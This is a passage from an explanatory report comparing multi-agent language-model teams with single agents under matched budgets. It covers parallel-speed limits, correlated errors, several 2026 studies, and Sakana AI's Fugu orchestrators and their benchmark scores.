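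Selection also costs more than running A alone, because both models have to attempt every task and something has to compare their answers. On the same budget, A could use more tokens on each task. If that raised its score from 70 to 75, the selector would have to be right on more than 19 of the 24 tasks that only one model solves, or 79%. The ceiling of 80, however, applies only to choosing between finished answers. A team that combines partial results might solve some of the 20 tasks that neither model solves alone.

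### The limit on parallel speed

A team can also be worth having because it finishes sooner. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computers, limits how much sooner. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, n workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Ten agents can be 5.3 times as fast if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.8 times as fast if half of it is. Even with unlimited agents the limits are 10 and 2. In the bank's case, agents can search news and filings at the same time, but whoever writes the conclusion has to wait for them.

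*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this law holds for teams of language models. Teams of one to five agents worked on three coding jobs: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a drawing. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions: highly parallel (p = 0.9), mixed (p = 0.5) and highly serial (p = 0.2). For five agents, the law limits the speedup to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. Every agent in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

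When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and the serial jobs gained almost nothing, as the law predicts. On the parallel jobs, the teams overall still fell significantly short of the limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The median speedup across all teams with preassigned subtasks was 1.36.

Teams that divided the work among themselves had a median speedup of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent. Their members edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work and started subtasks before the prerequisites were finished. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams whose work was preassigned. The one advantage of self-organization was that fast agents could pick up work from slow ones, and the average agent's wait for the slowest member fell from a median of 2.64 seconds to 1.42.

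Mieczkowski and colleagues found that on serial jobs, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent on average but worked only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organizing teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in November 2026. These figures appear in the preprint. The published abstract states the laws more firmly than the preprint does, according to Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), an entry on a site that rates new research. The tests involved only coding jobs whose dependencies the researchers had fixed beforehand. In open-ended research, nobody knows p at the start, and an agent may discover halfway through that two subtasks depend on each other. The poor results of self-organizing teams are a bad sign for an open market of agents with no orchestrator,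 though participants in such a market could divide work by agreed rules that these teams lacked.

### Correlated errors and the phase transition

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a team can gain by voting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyzes a hierarchy of voters. Many agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each slightly better than chance. They report in small groups to coordinators, and each coordinator passes its group's majority answer up to the next level until the answers reach the top. The hierarchy is needed only because context is limited. A coordinator that can read a million tokens, for example, has room for only 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each. With unlimited context, one central reader of all the reports would do at least as well, because it could imitate the hierarchy, as in the earlier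 argument.

An agent's edge is the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so an agent with 52.5% accuracy has an edge of 0.05. While edges are small, each level of the hierarchy multiplies the edge by about

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f)

In this formula, γ is the reliability of messages, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The factor f is how much a majority vote would amplify the edge if errors were independent, and it is 1.875 for groups of five. Correlation reduces the benefit of voting because, in this model, the whole group casts the same vote with probability ρ, and five identical votes are no more accurate than one.

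Suppose γ is 0.6, meaning coordinators misread one vote in five. If errors are independent, α is 1.125, so the edge grows by about an eighth at each level until it levels off. If errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, α is 0.86, and the edge shrinks at each level until the answer at the top is close to a coin flip. The phase transition in the paper's title occurs where α equals 1, at a correlation of about 0.24. Adding levels helps below that correlation but does harm above it.

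A team that improves as it grows may still lose to a single agent, because the single agent would also improve if it had the team's budget. Liu and colleagues show that the team's edge grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power s, where s = log α / log b and b is the group size. Suppose the single agent's edge grows in proportion to its budget raised to the power β. The team can overtake the single agent only if s is greater than β. Even then, the budget must become large enough to cover the team's messages before the team's growth levels off.

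When agents work in groups of five with perfect messages and independent errors, s is 0.39, and doubling the number of agents raises the team's edge by 31%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, doubling raises it by only 17%. A single agent that gains 25% from each doubling of its budget would eventually lose to the first team but stay ahead of the second. In this model s cannot exceed one half, so no team gains more than 41% from doubling.

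These results apply to agents that vote on a shared question, using one-bit messages and a simple majority. They don't cover the bank's team, whose members do different jobs and send each other pages of text. Liu and colleagues checked the boundary only in simulations that share the model's assumptions. They suggest estimating ρ for a real system by running several agents on the same tasks and measuring how often the agents fail together.

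Anchan and Sen show why that one number may not be enough. If a model fails on 5.5% of steps and the correlation between its samples is 0.12, voting could leave a failure rate anywhere from zero to 3.1%, however many samples vote, depending on how the shared failures are distributed. At high budgets, voting beats longer thinking if this remaining failure rate is lower than the error rate at which longer thinking stops helping.

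A pool of models from different developers has an advantage if those models fail on different tasks. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses information theory to explain why adding agents brings diminishing returns. According to Anchan and Sen's summary of that paper, similar agents soon stop contributing new information, while different ones continue to. Maryanskyy and colleagues offer indirect evidence from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Users declared a tie in 34.9% of comparisons within a model family and 28.8% of those between families. The difference is real but modest, and a tie shows only that two answers seemed equally good, not that both models would make the same mistake.

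## Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget

In theory, either one agent or a team could do better, so researchers have run experiments that give both the same model, tools and amount of computation. Teams mostly tie or lose on questions that a model can answer by reasoning alone. They do much better than one agent on some jobs that divide into independent parts, but much worse on some that don't.

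### Large gains on finance, large losses on planning

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The preprint covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest was GPT-5.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without checking them against each other. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs three workers. In a decentralized team, three agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also talk to each other.

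| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's score | Teams' scores, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web documents | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralized), +1.7% (independent) |
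| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

These changes are relative. On Finance Agent, single agents scored 34.9% on average and centralized teams scored 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, single agents scored 56.8% and independent teams scored 17.0%, a decrease of 70%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

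The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team split these three steps among three agents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. The merger question described earlier, from Finance Agent, suits a team because workers can research regulation, filings and operations separately.

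The worst result on PlanCraft came from independent teams, the weakest design, because they had no way to catch errors. But even the best team design did 39% worse than a single agent, so better coordination would have had to close a large gap.

The budgets in this study were less equal than they appear. Kim and colleagues state that they matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt on average. But centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) and had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The overhead of 58% to 515% mentioned earlier is exactly the increase in turns. Hybrid teams, for example, averaged 44.3 turns, 515% more than the 7.2 that single agents averaged. According to the appendix, a single agent was also limited to 10 iterations, while the three workers in a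 centralized team could use up to 45 between them.

If teams did have more computation, their losses are more convincing than their wins. They fell far behind on PlanCraft despite the advantage, but some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from the extra computation. *PACE* applies the same reasoning in its rule that a team's win is evidence for coordination only if the single agent used at least as much computation. If a single agent ties or wins using no more computation than the team, that rules out a benefit from coordination in that test.

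### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a general rule about when teams help. They report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above roughly 45% on a task, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. They call this capability saturation.

The threshold comes from a regression that predicts a system's score. One term is the number of agents, with a coefficient of 0.040, and another is the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's score, with a coefficient of −0.236. Because the second coefficient is negative, extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. Their effect reaches zero when that score is 0.17 standardized units (0.040/0.236), which the researchers convert to about 45%.

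That figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were known exactly, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it.

The evidence for saturation is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and there were only six benchmarks. When the researchers allowed for this, the interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They call saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score remained significant (p = 0.004), but on its own that coefficient mainly shows that all systems do better on easier tasks. In the adjusted analysis, designs that multiply errors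 still did worse when the single agent was already good (p = 0.030).

The rule also matched the outcome for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, the regression was fitted to data that included those results, and each score comes from only 20 tasks, so it is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. On average, single agents scored 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, but centralized teams still did much worse. Decentralized teams gained slightly on WorkBench, where single agents scored 62.9%.

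The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations it was not fitted to. It was better at ranking designs, and identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. Kim and colleagues then tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best.

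I would treat 45% as a rough sign that a team may not be worth trying, and first look at whether the work can be divided. Single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but using a team helped a great deal on Finance Agent and little or not at all on Terminal-Bench.

### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly by limiting thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The limits ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, two question sets that require a model to connect several facts. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

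The experiments used five team designs. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into ordered steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In another design, workers do independent subtasks in parallel. A third gives the whole question to four agents with different roles, including a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two agents answer and criticize each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer and a judge picks one answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and both question sets.

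| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most teams won at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set this result aside because so few tokens allow hardly any useful reasoning. The single agent had the best average at every higher limit. Its lead over the best team was three points at 1,000 tokens and had almost disappeared by 10,000. A user with plenty of computation could therefore choose a single agent or a team other than the sequential one, which stayed about four points behind.

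On MuSiQue, the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, differed from the averages. Debate beat the ordinary single agent by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering closed part of this gap. The confidence intervals overlap, so the result doesn't establish that debate is better, but it doesn't fit the idea that stronger models make teams useless.

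Giving one agent and a team the same token limit also doesn't ensure that they use the same number of tokens. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning when it worked alone and about 530 as a sequential team. The team still did worse, and by the rule in *PACE* that result is good evidence against the team.

Tran and Kiela examined the reasoning to see how each system failed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. When only the team was right, this breadth often led it to an answer the single agent never considered. When only the single agent was right, the team had usually drifted from the question. In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

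The researchers then tested their prediction about degraded contexts, using Qwen3 and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent was ahead when the damage was mild. The sequential team did better when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but it didn't overtake the single agent when they deleted words or added distracting sentences. Breaking the work into steps seems to help most when a context contains misleading or unreadable material, and less when it just contains more material. The bank might face this problem with a stack of badly scanned contracts.

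### Automatically designed teams against a simple vote

A critic could object that Tran and Kiela chose the wrong team designs. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design teams automatically. Some use practice problems to search for a good arrangement, some assemble a new team for each question, and one uses an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. They compared these systems with self-consistency, in which one model answers each question five times and the most common answer is chosen.

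The study doesn't match budgets, since self-consistency was usually cheaper. The table below shows GPT-5's results on four existing benchmarks, and its last columns show whichever of the six systems scored highest.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Cost | Best automatic team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 87.3% | $46 | 87.0% | $39 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Lite) | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% | $227 |
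| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% | $126 |
| Very hard mathematics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% | $1,288 |

The teams still lost on three of the four, even though picking the best of six systems after seeing the scores favors them. Other systems did far worse. MAS-Zero, for example, cost $1,370 on web research and scored 71.6%. That was about twenty times the cost of self-consistency, although Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the automatic systems as up to ten times as expensive.

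Mathematics was the exception. MAS-Zero's gain there cost eleven times as much, so it might reflect only the extra computation. But the system with the trained orchestrator scored 37.6% for $147, which was nearly four points higher than self-consistency and cost about a quarter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained on these problems, though GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, did not.

Jwalapuram and colleagues found little real collaboration or specialization in many of the teams. In a system called DyLAN, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately more than 90% of the time. Giving every agent the same generic role worked slightly better than making them experts in physics, chemistry and biology. Half of the 14 final designs from another system, AFlow, ran the same question three times and combined the answers. These results are strong evidence against current tools for designing teams, but they show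 less about what a well-designed team could do.

To test that, the researchers built a task that suits a team. Each problem contains price tables for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The solver has to work out when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and who could have done so first or last. GPT-5 with self-consistency solved 57.0% of these problems for $478. The best automatic team scored six percentage points higher at almost twice the cost.

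A team the researchers designed by hand solved 96.5% of the problems for $555. One agent turned each problem into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent extracted the relevant prices and a third did the calculations. An ordinary Python program ran these two steps for all the investors in parallel and compared the results.

This is the clearest win for a team on a nearly equal budget, but its conditions are hard to repeat. The same researchers designed the task and the team, so they knew exactly how every problem divides. The program also made the team's final comparison, which the single agent had to make in its own reasoning. A single agent that wrote and ran a program might have closed much of the gap. The result supports dividing a job along known lines and giving each part a clean context, but it doesn't show that a team could find those lines itself,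 as an orchestrator would have to with an unfamiliar request.

### Why one study found the opposite

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) reports that teams of agents make better use of computation than single agents. The paper, presented at a student research workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, compared single-agent and team methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The methods used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, compressed to run on less memory.

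A single attempt scored 64.3%. Self-consistency with 10 samples scored 68.7%. With comparable computation, debate with four agents and two rounds scored 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents scored 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer, read each other's answers and answer again before one copy writes the final version. Self-consistency was the best choice with less than about three times the computation of a single attempt.

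These margins are small, and each score has a confidence interval of about three points either way. However, Wunderlich and colleagues report similar patterns with another benchmark and a smaller model. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to adjust, while self-consistency has one, so choosing the best result for each method gives the teams more chances to score well by luck.

The choice of baseline explains much of the wider disagreement about teams, but it can't explain this study's results, because the study did compare teams with self-consistency. *PACE* re-analyzes nine published studies and shows how much the baseline matters. In data from Choi and colleagues, for example, debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, which is better than a single attempt (67.0%) but worse than a simple vote among five answers (74.7%). Across the studies that reported both baselines, teams beat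 a single attempt in 123 comparisons but lost the advantage in 53 of them when the baseline was a vote. Six of the nine studies set out to question teams, so the collection isn't a fair sample of the field.

The way the researchers counted computation more likely explains the Göttingen result. They estimated running time, including the time a chip needs to fetch the model's weights from memory, while others count tokens. Agents in a team read a lot of each other's text, and reading takes less time per token than writing because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Counting tokens therefore makes teams seem to use more computation than estimating their running time does.

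*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compares three rounds of debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent answers, using 23 small open models from eleven developers. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as voting, but it took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens when the text the models read is included. Debate therefore costs about the same as voting if a user pays only for generated text, but it costs more for no gain in accuracy if the user also pays for reading.

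Ferreira's group also found an error that could affect other studies. Some debates grew too long for the context window, and the software cut off text without warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before the group fixed this and matched it afterward.

*PACE* includes a test at equal token counts, with Llama 3.1 8B and 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 1.5 points below self-consistency, a difference that could easily be chance, and mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below it. This contradicts the Göttingen result on the same benchmark. The model in *PACE* was much smaller, but Wunderlich and colleagues found mixture-of-agents efficient with that model too, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. Part of the explanation may be how the studies counted the budget, or how many rounds the agents had to read each other's answers, since the *PACE* version had two layers of agents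 and the best Göttingen version had four.

Whichever count is right, these studies differ by a few points on questions where every agent sees the same text. Teams gained 28 points on Finance Agent, where each agent could look for different information. The type of task matters far more than the method of coordination, and even the same benchmark can amount to two different tasks. Single agents averaged 31.8% on BrowseComp-Plus in Kim and colleagues' tests, but GPT-4o alone scored 64.5% in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, so the two groups must have set it up differently. Compared with single agents, the best teams did slightly better in Kim and colleagues' harder version and worse in Jwalapuram and colleagues' easier one.

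But splitting up the evidence is not enough to make a team useful. In another *PACE* test, similar to the clue puzzles described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it saw all the clues. Five copies that each saw only some of the clues and debated answered 18.2% correctly and used 30 times as many tokens.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (Gao et al., 2025) found that the benefits of teams shrink as the underlying models get better. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that study, frontier models working alone often did better than teams. Both readings of Sutton's argument would predict this result for hand-designed teams on a fixed set of tasks.

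Not all results show the team advantage shrinking as models improve. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. The single agent and the sequential team both improved with newer generations, but the single agent was usually slightly ahead, so there was no team advantage to shrink. The newer models that Kim and colleagues tried on BrowseComp-Plus gained more from teams than the original nine had on average. The best of four team designs raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 36% to 50%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%, and GPT-5.2's from 45% to only 48%. Picking the best design exaggerates these gains, but two of the three are large.

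On the investor problems, the hand-designed team helped stronger models more. It raised accuracy by half a point for GPT-4o, 10 points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and almost 40 points for GPT-5. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a team needs a minimum level of competence, because GPT-4o made mistakes within the subtasks that no orchestration could correct.

These findings are consistent with each other if the benefit of a team first rises and then falls as models improve, because weak models can't do their parts reliably and strong ones can do the whole task alone. For harder tasks, the benefit would peak at a higher level of model ability. Gao and colleagues' result would then hold for any particular task once models are good enough at it, but it wouldn't imply that teams will become useless in general.

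A proper test of this would repeat the experiments on models from late 2026, but nobody appears to have done that with matched budgets. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) does compare a single agent with a team using one such model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Each planned the same eight electricity systems, aiming to keep costs low. In five systems the two plans cost exactly the same, and in New York, Mexico and South Africa the team's plan was slightly more expensive. The identical costs suggest that both had found the best plan available, in which case a team could not have done better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about harder problems.

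The older experiments also involved short jobs. Single agents in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven turns, but the strongest theoretical argument for using several contexts applies to jobs long enough to fill a single one. Anchan and Sen cite a system that completed a million-step task without an error by treating each step as a separate subtask. They write that no single agent comes close to that, but the comparison doesn't use equal budgets, and few tasks can be divided into a million known steps.

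### Most of these teams are copies

Nearly all the teams in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, so the results are weak evidence about specialists from different developers. The few tests of mixed teams are not encouraging. Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations of models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than orchestrated teams using only the stronger model. Debates between different models scored 2 points higher than debates among copies of the stronger model. But 12 of the 13 combinations paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, so they mostly measured the effect of adding a weaker member. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers, scored 17%, which was 20 points below the all-Gemini team.

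Wunderlich and colleagues also mixed large and small versions of Llama. Five large copies that proposed answers scored 71.4%, and replacing two of them with small ones reduced the score to 67.5%. Three large copies alone had scored 70.1%, so adding the two small ones seems to have lowered the score.

Ferreira and colleagues come closest to testing a team of different models at a matched budget. They assembled 80 teams of three models from different families and had each team debate for three rounds. They then took a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models, which matched the number of answers in the debate. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, even though debate in mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% in teams made of copies of one model. A team's accuracy depended on how good its members were, not on how much they differed.

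That result counts against debate more than against mixing models, because the winning vote also used three different models. The models were all small, general ones answering the same short questions. None of these teams included what most people mean by a specialist, a model that its developer had trained for one part of a job.

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same tools to make the comparison fair, so their design also does not measure any advantage from private tools or data. If the company that reads filings for the bank also holds thousands of private loan contracts, its agent could be worth paying for even if a single agent with the same contracts would do the job better.

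## Benchmark scores of systems that combine several companies' models

Sakana AI's Fugu is a much better test of mixing models than the experiments above, where most teams consisted of copies of one model. When Fugu went on general sale in June 2026, its pool of models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The stronger of Fugu's two versions outscored all three on seven of eleven benchmarks. However, it could use more computation than they did, and many of the scores came from different test setups.

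### How Fugu learns to choose a worker

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. Fugu chooses one worker for each input and sends the input to it. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan that can involve several workers.

Fugu chooses a worker by scoring each one. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text so far. Sakana AI added a small component that turns one hidden state into a score for each worker. This takes far less time than generating a written decision, so Fugu responds about as fast as a single frontier model.

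Training had two stages. In the first, every worker attempted each of a large set of questions several times, and its reward on a question was its average score over those attempts. A softmax function then turned the rewards into target shares:

target share of a worker = exp(its reward / τ) / (sum of exp(reward / τ) over all workers)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the shares favor the worker with the highest reward. Suppose three workers have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on a question, and τ is 0.2. Dividing the rewards by τ gives 4, 3 and 1, whose exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 77.4, gives shares of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training adjusts Fugu so that the shares it assigns to the workers come close to targets like these.

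If there were only two workers, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.78, the softmax would give them shares of 0.52 and 0.48. A simpler target of 1 for the best worker and 0 for the others would teach Fugu to favor the first worker completely, based on a difference that could easily be luck.

Matching these shares does not maximize Fugu's success rate. If Fugu chose workers at random in the proportions of the first example, it would answer correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 80% if it always used the first worker. The second stage therefore trains Fugu on long jobs and rewards it only for finishing them. Sakana AI built these jobs from sessions in programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and Fugu can choose a different worker at each turn.

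An evolutionary search makes many random variations of Fugu's settings, runs whole jobs with each one, and averages the most successful to get the starting point for the next round. The search is practical because Sakana AI kept the number of adjustable settings very small. The whole jobs also showed that some models planned well but were unreliable at editing files or reacting to errors, which had not been visible from single questions.

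Fugu has to choose a worker before any of them has answered. This is harder than choosing between two models' finished answers, as in the earlier example, but Fugu only needs to run one worker at a time.

### How Fugu-Ultra learns to write workflows

Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step specifies a subtask, the worker that should do it, and the earlier results that worker may read. For the bank's merger report, Gemini might first read the filings, GPT-5.5 might then calculate the merged company's debt from Gemini's notes, and Opus might write the report from both results.

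Fugu-Ultra learned to do this through reinforcement learning. For each training task, it wrote a group of plans, and the workers carried them out. A plan earned 0 if the software couldn't parse it, 0.5 if it parsed but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the final answer was correct. Training then compared each plan's reward with the group's average. If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so plans like the first become more likely and plans like the last become less likely. Plans that earn exactly the average have no effect, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every plan succeeds.

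Sakana AI can train only the orchestrator this way, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese company that trained its Kimi model to direct a swarm of agents, owns the model its agents run on.

The access lists also prevent workers from seeing all of each other's work. Sakana AI argues that if each worker could see everything the previous one had done, the first would determine the approach of all the others, and their contributions would be redundant. Workers therefore see only their own actions and the results on their list, although they can also see tool use from earlier requests in the same conversation.

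The report gives two examples of models helping each other. In a task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 built a package server and took a reply to mean that it was reachable. Opus then discovered that the reply had come from a leftover process, and GPT-5.5 used Opus's findings to finish the task. In a trivia question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave a partly wrong answer, and a second instance of Gemini combined the correct parts. A system that could only choose between the first two answers would have failed. Sakana AI picked these examples, so they don't show how often models help each other in this way.

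### Scores against Fugu's own workers

| Benchmark | Task | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three named workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder competitive programming | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
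| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about scientific charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking | Customer service conversations | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
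| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding passages in long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra's largest leads, about four to five points, are in programming. It leads by five questions out of 2,500 on Humanity's Last Exam, too few to matter, and by two or three out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. It trails slightly on SciCode and both long-context tests.

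No worker was best on every benchmark, so beating the best worker on each one is a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of any single worker over the eleven benchmarks, at 70.5. Using the best worker for each benchmark would raise the average to 72.8. Fugu averages 71.9 and Fugu-Ultra 74.4. Averaging such different tests is crude, but the results suggest that someone who knows which model suits each kind of work could get more than half of Fugu-Ultra's advantage over GPT-5.5 by choosing models themselves.

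The rest could come from extra computation. Sakana AI set the single models to their maximum reasoning effort, but Fugu-Ultra could use up to five such workers on one question. The report doesn't compare Fugu-Ultra with five attempts by the best worker, so by the rule in *PACE*, its wins are not yet evidence that coordination helps.

The ordinary Fugu is more informative because it uses only one worker at a time. On Terminal-Bench it scored two points higher than GPT-5.5, the best worker, by switching models during a job and bringing in Opus at critical points in debugging. This is modest but fairly direct evidence that a mixed pool can beat its best member without running a whole team of models on every task.

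On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Fugu scored 10.2 points lower than Opus 4.8. In theory, Fugu could have matched Opus by sending every task to Opus. Either Fugu chose models badly, or Opus does worse in Sakana AI's test setup than in Anthropic's.

### Differences between the test setups

The second explanation is quite possible. Sakana AI ran Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, but used the scores that the workers' developers had reported. When it announced a beta version of Fugu in April, Sakana AI had run Gemini 3.1 in mini-SWE-agent itself and measured a score of 48.4. The June table lists Gemini's score as 54.2. This 5.8-point difference is larger than Fugu-Ultra's published 4.5-point lead over Opus. If Anthropic's setup raises Opus's score in the same way, Fugu-Ultra's lead would be larger under equal conditions.

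Differences in test setup probably exaggerate Fugu-Ultra's lead on LiveCodeBench. In April, the beta version of Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2 and the best worker scored 92.4. In June, Fugu-Ultra again scored 93.2, but the best worker scored only 88.5. Opus fell from 92.4 to 87.8 and GPT from 92.1 to 85.3, even though both were newer versions. The workers' June scores came from Vals AI, a company that runs its own version of the test. Most of the increase in Fugu-Ultra's lead, from 0.8 to 4.7 points, therefore probably comes from the change of test.

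Sakana AI also fixed faults in two tests. It stopped LiveCodeBench's software from rejecting valid programs that read their input in a particular way, and updated old packages that made correct SciCode solutions fail. For SciCode, it took the workers' scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, another testing company. Fugu's lead on SciCode is 1.2 points, or three or four of the 288 subproblems, so a small difference in the testing software could explain it.

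LiveCodeBench Pro gives the fairest comparison because Sakana AI ran the worker models itself, in the same setup as Fugu. Fugu-Ultra, which can use several workers on a question, scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5. The ordinary Fugu, which cannot, scored 0.6 points lower.

Sakana AI also ran longer projects under identical settings. In one, an agent repeatedly edited the code that trains a small language model, ran 123 experiments and kept the changes that helped. The score was the number of bits the small model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model averaged 0.9781. This gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation of Fugu-Ultra's results, 0.0019, so the two effectively tied.

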